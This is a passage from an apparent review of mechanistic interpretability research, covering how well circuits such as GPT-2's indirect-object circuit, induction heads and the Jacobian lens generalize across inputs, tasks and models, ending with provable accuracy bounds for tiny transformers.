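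They tested the hand-built IOI circuit and circuits from three automatic methods. When activations outside the circuit were replaced with averages, the circuits agreed with the model on 97.3 to 99.5 percent of the sentences it got right, but on only 11.4 to 41.7 percent of its errors (15.2 percent for the hand-built circuit). The automatic methods all searched for circuits that matched the model's full output probabilities, including where the model was wrong, so a search target that favoured correct answers can't explain the gap.

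Circuits may agree with the model less often on its errors because the model prefers those answers by only small margins, which any small disturbance can reverse. To check this, Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers that the model had preferred by similarly small margins. This removed the gap for one circuit in Llama-3.1 8B on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The circuit agreed with the model on 80.0 percent of all correct answers, but on only 46.7 percent of those with small margins and 54.9 percent of errors. On IOI, the gap remained after matching.

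They then tried to repair the hand-built circuit by adding attention heads at particular token positions, choosing 63 additions from 3,574 candidates. On 26,000 new sentences, which included 225 errors, the enlarged circuit reproduced 75.1 percent of the errors, up from 14.2 percent, a gain of 137 sentences. Its agreement on correct answers fell from 99.34 to 98.93 percent, a loss of 106 sentences. Random additions of the same kind reproduced at most 41.3 percent of the errors, and shifting the circuit's output towards "John" reproduced 20.4 percent. The repair makes the explanation much larger than the original 26 heads.

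Many of the recovered errors depended on the object. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the information that the added heads read from the object with the corresponding information from a sentence about a snack, the circuit returned to the correct name in 107 of the 137 cases. The published algorithm uses only the names, so the object shouldn't matter. The failures with kisses and necklaces, found by a different method, also suggest that it does. The original circuit therefore seems to leave out an influence on GPT-2's choice.

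### Simplified models outside their training conditions

Researchers often simplify a network's activations before interpreting them, for example by keeping only the few directions in which they vary most. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tests whether the simplified model still behaves like the original on unfamiliar inputs.

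Researchers trained two-layer transformers on sequences of brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. To close a bracket correctly, the model has to find the most recent one that is still open. After `([{}`, for instance, the next closing bracket must be `]`. The researchers then reduced the vectors that determine attention in the second layer to a few directions and ran the model with these reduced vectors.

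With only four directions, the simplified model made nearly all the same predictions as the original on new sequences whose pattern of opening and closing had appeared in training. On new patterns, the original still got almost everything right, but the simplified model often made different predictions, so anyone who relied on it would have underestimated how well the original generalizes.

In a different simplification, Friedman and colleagues forced the second layer to attend to a single token instead of spreading its attention. The simplified model matched the original everywhere except on brackets nested more deeply than in training, where the original's accuracy was about 75 percent and the simplified model's was slightly higher. So a simplified model can overestimate the original's accuracy as well as underestimate it.

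The four directions seem to have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, and lost the finer detail needed for unfamiliar patterns. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* suggests that a network may represent an important feature only weakly, so a method that keeps the strongest directions will drop it. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), for example, a small network still identified an easy feature perfectly when two directions were kept, but its accuracy on a hard feature stayed at chance until at least four were kept.

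The same thing happened, though less consistently, in four-layer models trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplifying one head at a time changed more predictions in JavaScript, PHP and Go than in Java. The worst case was a head that apparently helps to copy words from earlier in the code. Simplifying it left 75 percent of predictions on repeated words unchanged in Java, but as few as 61 percent in the other languages. Deeper nesting within Java made no visible difference, possibly because human-written code contains other clues about which bracket comes next. These are all small models, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time.

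### Reworded prompts

Rewording a task can change the mechanism the model uses, or only the list of components that a circuit search returns. It is hard to tell which has happened.

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the IOI circuit on sentences that repeat the indirect object's name, so that "Mary" appears two or three times. The published IOI algorithm should fail on these sentences because both names are repeated, yet the circuit still favored the right name. They trace this to a side effect of the ablation. The likely reason is that the circuit includes the heads that detect repetition only at the second "John", so ablating everything else removes the signal that "Mary" is also repeated. When Nainani and colleagues searched for circuits on the reworded sentences, they found all the original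 heads again, with extra connections.

Even when the same heads are found, the mechanism may differ. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate IOI circuit for each prompt, along with the signals that make each head attend where it does. GPT-2's circuits grouped by the order of the names, while Pythia-160M's depended on smaller changes of wording. Heads received systematically different signals in different groups. Similarly, circuits for IOI sentences in four languages shared components, but the signals were often specific to one language.

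A more direct test is to run a circuit from one version of a task on another version. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, did this with 32 variants of four tasks in three models. The variants differed in wording, subject matter or complexity, such as three people instead of two. Circuits transferred in both directions in 43 of 136 pairs, in one direction only in 86, and in neither in 7. On the task of tracking which object is in which box, a circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. The study counted any shortfall larger than the sampling noise as a failure, so some failures were smaller than this one.

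The same study shows why a single circuit would not reveal this. The researchers searched for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using an equal mix of arithmetic and box problems. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes, at least as high as that of circuits found for each task alone. Those separate circuits failed on each other's task, scoring −0.17 and 0.12. Nearly all the edges in the mixed circuit also appeared in one or both of the separate ones, so the search had probably merged two mechanisms. A high score on a dataset of IOI sentences could likewise come from several mechanisms.

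### Different circuits that do the same work

The opposite mistake is to see two mechanisms where there is one. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used a simple copying task, in which a sequence like "A B C D … A B C" should continue with "D". They filled the sequences with random words and varied only how common those words were in the training data. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, with three repeats per model for each of four frequency bands and a mixed control.

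At first sight, the circuits looked specialized. Those from the same band overlapped slightly more than those from different bands, by 0.013 to 0.032 on the Jaccard index, and in the larger models most edges were missing from at least one condition. To find out whether the band-specific edges did anything for their own band, Bayat Makou and colleagues added them to the edges that all conditions shared, and calculated

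$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average accuracy gain on the other conditions}}{\text{accuracy gain on the edges' own band}}.$$

If edges from rare words raised accuracy on rare words by 20 points and on the rest by 18, the efficiency would be 90 percent. A truly specialized set would score far lower. Measured efficiency ranged from 81 percent in the smallest model to 97 percent in the largest, while the same number of random edges hardly helped. Only 1 to 2 percent of the band-specific edges appeared in all three repeats. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that these edges are mostly by-products of the search. When two connections can serve the same function, a small difference in the data determines which one the program removes.

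A null result like this could just mean that the test is too weak. To check, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two different rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that the rules used different components. Their method detected the difference, but it could still miss an advantage of less than about one to three percentage points, or specialization at particular token positions. A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement gave broadly the same result.

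This is compatible with the 93 pairs of variants that failed to transfer in at least one direction. Replacing common words with rare ones doesn't change the copying task, but asking about the eighth box instead of the first may well require a new mechanism. In both studies, overlap between circuits is a poor guide to whether they transfer. In the experiments by Rai and colleagues, the median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred only one way. The two nearly separate groups of subject-verb circuits that Wu and colleagues found in GPT-2 small may therefore be two mechanisms or one. Running each group's circuits on the other group's prompts would test which.

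### Whether a circuit is specific to its task

We might learn little about a task from a circuit that works on every wording of it if the same components also appear in the circuits for every other task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured this overlap in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about colors, and the easy and challenging parts of the ARC science questions.

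They scored components with two attribution methods. EAP-IG is the stepwise version of edge attribution patching. RelP replaces the gradient with a signal designed to preserve the total attribution as it passes back through the layers. For each of 1,000 prompts $i$, the highest-scoring 10 percent of components form a circuit $C_i$. The task's circuit $S$ contains every component that appears in at least half of these circuits.

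Reuse is the average share of a single prompt's circuit that the task's circuit covers:

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S\cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

Necessity compares the damage from removing $S$ with the damage from removing a random set $R$ of the same size and mix of component types:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}(R\text{ removed}) - \text{acc}(S\text{ removed})}{\text{acc}(\text{full model})}$$

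If a model scores 90 percent normally, 75 percent without the random set and 30 percent without the circuit, necessity is (75 − 30)/90, or 50 percent.

The specificity gap for a task is the drop in its accuracy from removing its own circuit, minus the average drop from removing each of the other five tasks' circuits. If removing the addition circuit lowers addition accuracy by 60 points and removing the others lowers it by 59 on average, the gap is 1 point, and there is little reason to call that circuit an addition circuit. Li and Subramani measured all these accuracies on 200 prompts that they had not used to find the circuits.

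They did everything twice, once treating whole attention heads and MLP blocks as the components and once using individual MLP neurons.

| Components | Method | Median reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

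Circuits of heads and blocks were consistent across prompts but hardly specific to the task, while neuron circuits were task-specific but had little consistency from one prompt to the next. The model with the fewest MLP neurons of the five has 229,376. Each prompt's circuit in that model has about 22,900 neurons, and 3.9 percent of that is only about 900. Li and Subramani hoped that SAE latents might be both consistent and specific, but in Gemma-2-2B, the only model where they tried them, latents behaved much like neurons.

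Most circuits passed the necessity test, which is the kind of evidence papers usually offer. However, the Boolean logic circuits had high reuse but low necessity, and removing the neuron circuit for IOI did not change IOI accuracy.

MLP blocks explain much of the overlap between tasks. In the two Gemma models, they made up over 93 percent of the EAP-IG circuits. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, so two circuits of 20 blocks each would have to share at least 14, whatever the tasks were. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six tasks shared 17 components. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the start token. A model probably needs most of its MLP blocks to do any task well, just as GPT-2 small could no longer do the IOI task when Wang and colleagues removed all its later MLPs.

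That raises a doubt about the 0.7-point gap. If removing either of two circuits breaks the model, accuracy falls to its minimum both times and the gap is close to zero, even if one circuit matters more. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions when they replaced activations with averages instead of zeros, which usually disrupts a model less. They also tried removing only the components that belonged to one task's circuit and not to another's. For most tasks, this hurt the other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more. The exception was addition, which lost 95 percent of its accuracy when its components were removed, while the other tasks lost 25 percent.

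The choice of method affected which components were in a circuit more than the choice of task did. EAP-IG and RelP circuits of heads and blocks for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56. If each circuit had 20 components, the circuits from the two methods would share seven or eight, and the circuits for the two tasks would share about 14. Someone who compared an EAP-IG circuit for addition with a RelP circuit for IOI could easily mistake a difference between the methods for a difference between the tasks.

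The results also weaken an argument from earlier work. Other researchers had found that IOI and a task about colored objects share 78 percent of their attention heads in GPT-2 medium, and took this as a sign of a shared algorithm. That may be right for those two tasks, but addition and science questions also have heavily overlapping circuits and are very unlikely to share an algorithm in any interesting sense. Li and Subramani allow for a more positive reading, in which models build general-purpose parts that they reuse everywhere and that deserve study in their own right. Even then, the overlap would make it hard to disable one ability without harming others.

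Sun reports in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* that the stability of a model's circuit across inputs can predict some aspects of how well the model generalizes. Because reuse depends so much on which components are considered, any such prediction has to specify whether it is about blocks, neurons or something else.

### What a synthetic task leaves out

Some of these failures went unnoticed because the datasets excluded the inputs that would have revealed them. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes keeping only the IOI sentences that the model gets right. This makes sense for a study of how GPT-2 succeeds, but it removes the errors that exposed the missing heads. The usual IOI generator also restricts names to single tokens, and many tests compare only the two names, so they miss cases where the model ranks "the" above both.

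A held-out test set, which researchers set aside before they start searching, protects against results that are due to luck. With 3,574 candidate additions to the IOI circuit and few errors to fit, some additions would have looked useful by chance. The jump from 14.2 to 75.1 percent is believable because Zhang and colleagues measured it on sentences that played no part in the choice. A private test set, which only the organizers of a benchmark can see, also stops people from adjusting a method until it does well on the test. An AI agent can't have memorized the prompts in a private test set, although it may still remember the published circuit.

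Neither kind of test set covers inputs that the generator never produces. The bracket model with four directions passed a held-out test almost perfectly and failed only when Friedman and colleagues changed the pattern of the brackets. For IOI, a researcher could run a similar test by holding out whole templates and objects instead of a random share of the sentences. For example, they could find a circuit using sentences that never mention kisses or necklaces, then test whether it explains how GPT-2 handles sentences that do.

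## Whether a finding on one model holds for other models

Holding out templates and objects tests whether an explanation works on new sentences, but only in GPT-2 small. For claims about language models in general, a study of that network has a sample size of one.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, borrows two terms from psychology. Idiographic research describes an individual case, while nomothetic research looks for general laws. An idiographic study of GPT-2 small does not need to test other models. But Trott argues that most interpretability researchers are looking for general laws, so they have to specify the population of models those laws cover, called the reference class.

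Trott defines a model instance as a network with a particular architecture, initial parameters and training dataset. A finding about one instance could be meant to cover every retraining of GPT-2 small, every transformer trained on English, or every possible language model. Nobody can draw a random sample of all possible language models, and the available ones are those that companies or research groups trained for their own reasons. Trott notes that cognitive science has a similar problem because it long relied too heavily on English speakers from Western, industrialized countries.

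The confidence bounds for repeated training runs don't apply to a collection of published models. Finding a mechanism in ten out of ten published models sets no lower bound on how common it is in language models in general, because the ten are not a random sample and may share much of their design and training text.

Researchers can now check several models quickly. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, ran one search method on six models from different families, from GPT-2 small to the 2.8-billion-parameter Phi-2. Each run on 256 examples took between 86 and 366 seconds, with no tuning for particular families. Trott argues that even if researchers could analyze each new model, they would still need an account of what makes two models alike to make sense of all the circuits they found. The search also requires access to the weights, which companies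 often keep private.

### What two models can have in common

Comparing circuits across models is harder than finding them. Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, imagines a paper that reports two "noun phrase heads" in Pythia-14M, which link "quick" and "brown" to "fox". They are heads 1 and 2 in layer 4. Head numbers within a layer are arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect heads 1 and 2 to do this job in another network, even one with the same architecture and training data. Trott proposes five ways in which the finding might still carry over:

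- Function: components in both models do the same job. Knocking out the noun phrase heads should cause similar errors in each.
- Position: the components are in similar places. This could mean the same layer number or the same relative depth, in which case layer 4 of 6 would correspond to layer 8 of 12.
- Development: the components appear at a similar point in training, such as after 2 billion tokens.
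- Relation: the components connect to others in the same way. An induction head, for example, depends on a head in an earlier layer that attends to the previous token.
- Configuration: the components have a similar geometry in their weights or activations.

Researchers have studied configuration least. Trott knew of no work on it for induction heads. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, have since described a fairly simple structure in the weight matrices that implement an induction head. They proved that training in their simplified setting stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the possible weights, and found that three of those dimensions account for the induction head's emergence. If other models had the same structure, they would correspond in configuration.

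Trott considers function the only one of the five that two circuits must share to count as doing the same thing. Whether two circuits match therefore depends on how narrowly a researcher defines the function. The clock and pizza networks match if the function is defined as modular addition, but not if it is defined as adding angles.

### Previous-token heads in 36 networks

To try out the framework, Trott measured position and development for one of the simplest mechanisms in a transformer, a head that attends to the previous token. The sample was nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), with 16 checkpoints per network. Each network read sentences from ten English stories, and each head received the score

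$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i,\,i-1),$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in the sentence and $A_h(i,i-1)$ is the attention from token $i$ to the one before it. A head that always looks one token back scores 1.

In all four model sizes, strong previous-token attention appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion of the 300 billion training tokens. A single smooth curve fitted to the highest-scoring head in every model at every checkpoint explained 95 percent of the variance. In larger models, scores began to rise slightly earlier, rose faster and reached higher levels.

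The curves for different seeds of one size had an average correlation of 0.99, and the curves for different sizes averaged 0.95. Curves that all start low and rise once will correlate strongly even if they rise at somewhat different times, so these correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The shared onset is better evidence, but the early checkpoints are at steps 256, 512 and 1,000, so networks whose onsets differ by nearly a factor of two can appear to start together.

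The heads were much less consistent in where they appeared. In Pythia-14M they tended to form in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others, and their positions showed little agreement between model sizes. The results on position also changed when Trott measured previous-token attention relative to each token's attention to itself, but the results on timing did not.

Trott measured only where the heads attend and did not ablate them, so some may contribute little to the models' predictions. All 36 networks also share a family and a training dataset. Trott chose this easy case deliberately, reasoning that findings that don't generalize here are unlikely to generalize anywhere. The larger project needed the timing to be consistent, but this result provides little evidence about whether a more complicated circuit would recur in Llama.

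### Induction heads as a general mechanism

Induction heads are the best candidate for a mechanism that most transformers share. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head finds the earlier "cat", attends to the word after it and makes "sat" more likely. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head as one that, on repeated sequences of random tokens, attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raises that token's logit.

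"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" studied 34 transformers during training and performed over 50,000 head ablations. Induction heads formed early in training in models of every size that had more than one layer. They need at least two layers because they depend on a previous-token head in an earlier layer.

Olsson and colleagues also made the bolder claim that these heads might account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They measured this ability as the drop in the model's loss (its prediction error) from the 50th token to the 500th. It improved sharply just as the heads formed. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed to match.

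In small models, removing induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues rate their evidence that these heads produce most in-context learning as strong and causal in small models without MLPs, but only medium and correlational in large models. They argue that many measurements change smoothly with size, so the simplest explanation is that the mechanism stays the same. This is reasonable, but as they acknowledge, there could be a confounder: something else that forms at the same time could account for part of the in-context learning in large models.

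A later ablation study shows why it helps to intervene at each size. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) removed all the induction heads from models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, then tested them on synthetic sequences. The two smaller models fell to chance, while the largest did much worse than before but still beat chance. Removing the same number of random heads did little harm, so the induction heads matter at all three sizes. But the 3-billion-parameter model either had another way to do part of the task or had induction heads that the researchers missed.

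Trott suggests two reasons why induction heads recur so widely across models. Their function concerns tokens, the units the model works with, rather than a concept that a researcher brought to the model. Repeating an earlier sequence also directly helps the model predict the next token, which is what training rewards. Previous-token heads meet both conditions too. It would be riskier to assume that a head that tracks indirect objects recurs in other models.

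### The same algorithm in different heads

The IOI circuit has generalized fairly well to larger models. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues extracted circuits for four tasks from Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at each of 154 checkpoints. They also measured task performance in models of up to 12 billion parameters.

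Individual heads changed function during training. In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 had become a name mover by 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion. Near the end of training, the model's main successor head, which predicts the next item in a series such as 11, 12, lost that function just as a head six layers later gained it. The model's performance stayed stable throughout. A list of name movers made at 20 billion tokens would have been out of date by 40 billion, even though the network and seed were the same.

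To check whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues worked out the IOI circuit in the fully trained Pythia-160M and found the same three broad steps as in GPT-2 small, ending with a group of heads that acts directly on the names' scores. They then measured the importance of each step by ablation:

$$\text{importance} = \frac{\text{effect of ablating the heads in question}}{\text{effect of ablating every head that could play that part}}$$

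Importance was generally above 50 percent, and above 70 percent for the final group. It stayed fairly steady across checkpoints and was also high in the larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters.

Pythia-160M had none of the duplicate-token heads that help the larger models detect the repeated name. Pythia did have the type of head that works against the right answer in GPT-2 small, but in Pythia it lowered the wrong name's score, which favored the right answer. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits, with correlations between model size and number of components from 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task, so circuits in other models won't necessarily have 26 heads.

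This is good evidence that the broad algorithm stays the same across scales within one family, but weaker evidence that it is complete at every scale. The researchers counted only heads that passed tests for types already known from GPT-2. An importance of just over 50 percent means other heads could be doing something new. Tigges and colleagues also chose tasks that small models can do, and warn that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms.

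There is less evidence from different model families. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports that modular arithmetic circuits in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models were 52 to 82 percent similar in structure. It cautions against calling such patterns universal, since the rest of the structure differed. Judging whether the reported similarity is high would require knowing how similar unrelated circuits in these models are.

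### Predicting a larger model's circuit

If mechanisms carry over from small models to large ones, the small model's circuit should help locate the large model's. In *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested this on pairs of models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families.

In their main experiment, they started with a list $s$ of importance scores for the 528 attention heads and MLP blocks of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. They then learned a matrix $W$ that converts these into scores for the 700 components of a 3-billion-parameter one:

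$$\hat{s}_{\text{large}} = s_{\text{small}}\,W$$

During training, each predicted score becomes a number $m$ between 0 and 1, which mixes that component's normal activation with the one from a corrupted prompt:

$$\tilde{A} = m\,A_{\text{clean}} + (1-m)\,A_{\text{corrupt}}$$

Training adjusts $W$ so that the large model's output stays close to normal while as few components as possible keep their clean activations. In the hardest test, Shao and colleagues trained $W$ on five tasks and used it to predict the circuit for a sixth. They scored each circuit by its faithfulness, averaged over a range of circuit sizes. A random matrix scored 0.25 on every task.

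| Task | Direct search in the 3B model | Prediction from the 1B model |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Multiple choice | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Addition | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Subtraction | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| ARC, easy | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| ARC, challenging | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The predictions average 0.44, compared with 0.38 for direct search, but nearly all of that lead comes from arithmetic, where direct search did no better than the random matrix. On the science questions in ARC, direct search was better.

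A control comparison also weakens some of the results. When Shao and colleagues scrambled the small model's scores before applying $W$, they still got 0.40 on the easy ARC questions, so most of the improvement over random didn't depend on the small model's circuit. For subtraction, scrambling lowered the score to 0.25, as hoped. Predictions were worse when the two models differed more in size, and much worse in the Qwen 2.5 family. Learning $W$ also requires running the larger model, so the method can save computing time on a model researchers already have but can't be used on one they can't access.

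### An ability that the smaller models lacked

None of this helps when the small model can't do the task. Most circuit research in 2023 used models the size of GPT-2 small. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied how Google DeepMind's Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions with four options. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, roughly 600 times as many as GPT-2 small.

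They scored three Chinchilla models on whether each model ranked the letter of the right answer highest and, separately, on whether it ranked the text of that answer highest.

| Parameters | Right letter | Right text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The 7-billion-parameter model had apparently learned some of the answers but couldn't match them to letters, so even the most careful study of that model could not have found the letter-matching circuit.

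The standard tools worked on the large model. Out of 5,200 attention heads and MLPs, 45 accounted for 80 percent of the total positive direct effect on the right letter's logit. These included "correct letter" heads, which attend to the letter of the right answer and copy it to the output. Patching in all 45 recovered almost all of the model's performance. But the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects once the researchers counted indirect routes through the network, and Lieberum and colleagues had no satisfying explanation for this.

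The researchers found it easier to locate the heads in the large model than to work out what information the heads use. On ordinary questions, they could compress the signals that determine a head's attention into three dimensions without hurting performance. These dimensions seemed to encode an answer's place in the list, such as "second item". But when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, this explanation accounted for only part of the heads' behavior.

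The size threshold was specific to those models. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that the smaller ones failed because multiple-choice questions were rare in the training data, not because the task is hard for neural networks. By 2026, Shao and colleagues could use a multiple-choice circuit from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to predict one in a larger model. Grouping models only by parameter count would put that Llama model with the 1-billion-parameter Chinchilla, which performed at chance.

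### Findings from closed models

Researchers at AI companies can study large models directly instead of extrapolating from small ones. Their findings are still about particular models, and outsiders usually can't check them on the original weights. Anthropic's 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* studied Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to *J-Space* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, the Anthropic paper traced hidden multi-step reasoning, planning in poetry and circuits shared between languages.

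Anthropic's July 2026 paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for most experiments. It checked the main results on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and ran some analyses on Opus 4.6. Testing several models is better than testing one, but all four come from the same company and probably have much in common.

The paper introduces the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an activation would, on average, make the model more likely to produce now or later. For each layer $\ell$, it averages the effect of small changes in the residual stream on the final layer:

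$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Here $t$ is the position of the change, $t'$ is the position of the effect, and the average covers 1,000 prompts. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and converting the result to logits gives a ranked list of words. The paper argues that the corresponding directions form a small workspace that many parts of the model use for reasoning. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, gives the example prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens shows "spider", which is in neither the prompt nor the answer, and replacing it with "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6.

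Anthropic released code for the core methods and a demonstration on models with public weights, but not Claude's weights. Outsiders can therefore try to replicate the findings on another model, but they can't rerun the original experiments.

Neel Nanda, who leads a language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, attempted such a replication with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia on the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B. Anthropic gave them an advance draft and later published their results in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a collection of invited responses.

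| Experiment | Result in Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping a concept to change what the model reports | Weak but positive effect |
| Looking for a distinct band of workspace layers | Similar bands, less clean |
| Telling the model to hold something in mind | Moderate success |
| Reading and swapping concepts across languages | Replicated |
| Swapping the middle step of two-step recall | Some effect, but swapping the answer worked better |
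| Planning in poetry | Failed |
| Multi-step arithmetic | Failed |

The Qwen result on two-step recall leaves open a simpler explanation for why changing the middle step changes the output. In "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", the middle step is France and the answer is Paris. If the model represents the two similarly, changing "France" might alter the output only because it also partly changes "Paris". The Claude experiments provided evidence against this, because swapping the middle step worked better than swapping the answer in the workspace layers. In Qwen, swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy to separate the two.

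Nanda concludes that the core claims replicated, and suggests that the failures on poetry and arithmetic may come from experimental mistakes or from Qwen being a weaker model. Both explanations are plausible, but until someone repeats those experiments, it is also possible that Qwen does these tasks differently from Claude. The earlier paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku also reported planning in poetry and multi-step reasoning among its main findings. The Qwen experiments used a different method, so they don't directly test the circuits in that paper, but they give little support for extending those two findings to Qwen.

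The successful results also depend partly on what the lens tends to find. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) derives which directions the lens favors and uses this to explain earlier results. It takes no position on whether a global workspace exists. If the lens picks out the same kind of direction in any network, finding that kind in both Claude and Qwen is weaker evidence that both models have a global workspace. Interventions that change each model's behavior in the same specific way would be more convincing.

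Further attempts need not take much computation or programming. Nanda's team used 25 prompts instead of 1,000, and a coding agent implemented the method fairly well from the paper. They built a lens for a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model with four prompts, in about an hour on eight GPUs. It seemed to work reasonably well, though they did not check it very carefully.

### Whether larger models converge

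Some researchers expect these differences to shrink as models improve. Trott discusses the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which predicts that models represent the world more similarly as they grow and train on more data. If so, they may also develop similar mechanisms. The usual argument is that far fewer networks can do thousands of tasks well than can do one task well, so capable models have less room to differ.

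Trott's experiment gives this some support, since the curves for previous-token attention matched more closely between larger models. Tigges and colleagues also found that larger models' circuits changed less during training. Both results come from Pythia models, so they can't show that models from different companies converge.

Detailed findings on one model, and the methods built on them, would transfer more easily under strong universality, where models share both algorithms and internal representations. Under weak universality, where models share only algorithms, even a complete understanding of one model may not carry over to another, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

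Even strong convergence among large models would be little evidence that findings on small models hold for large ones. Under the hypothesis, two large, well-trained models should resemble each other, but GPT-2 small need not resemble either of them. Convergence could also come from shared training text instead of scale, in which case a model trained on very different text might not resemble the others. Trott cites one study that found analogous circuits in models trained on different languages, which suggests that shared text is not the whole explanation.

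A researcher who accepts the hypothesis could reasonably use a circuit from one large model as a first guess about another. They would still have to ablate the second model's components to find out which heads carry out the algorithm and whether disabling them stops the behavior.

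## What a proved guarantee about a small model takes

Testing a circuit on a sample of prompts can't rule out a failure on some other prompt. For a very small model with a synthetic task, researchers can prove a statement that covers every possible input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) does this for transformers that read a short list of numbers and output the largest.

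Each model has one layer, one attention head, no MLP and 8,320 parameters. In the main experiment, it reads a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these models from different seeds. On average, the models got 99.92 percent of all possible lists right.

### The theorem and the brute-force proof

The theorem has the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[f(x, M(x))\big] \ge b,$$

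where $M$ is one trained model, $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of inputs, and $f$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Gross and colleagues treat every list as equally likely, so the left side is simply the share of lists that the model gets right. The number $b$ is a lower bound. The true accuracy may be higher, but it can't be lower.

To prove the theorem, the researchers write a program that calculates $b$ from a model's weights, and they prove that $b$ never exceeds the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Running the program on a particular model then proves the bound for that model. The mathematical argument is the same for every model, so they measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

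The simplest program tries every input and counts the right answers. With four numbers there are $64^4$ = 16,777,216 lists, and checking them takes about $2^{47}$ operations, or 140 trillion. This brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy and needs no understanding of the model. But every extra number in the list multiplies the work by at least 64. A computer that could check a billion lists per second would need:

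| Length of list | Possible lists | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $1.7 \times 10^7$ | 0.02 seconds |
| 5 | $1.1 \times 10^9$ | 1 second |
| 10 | $1.2 \times 10^{18}$ | 37 years |
| 20 | $1.3 \times 10^{36}$ | $4 \times 10^{19}$ years |

For lists of 20, Gross and colleagues put the cost at about $2^{70}$ times that of training GPT-3.

### How an explanation shortens the proof

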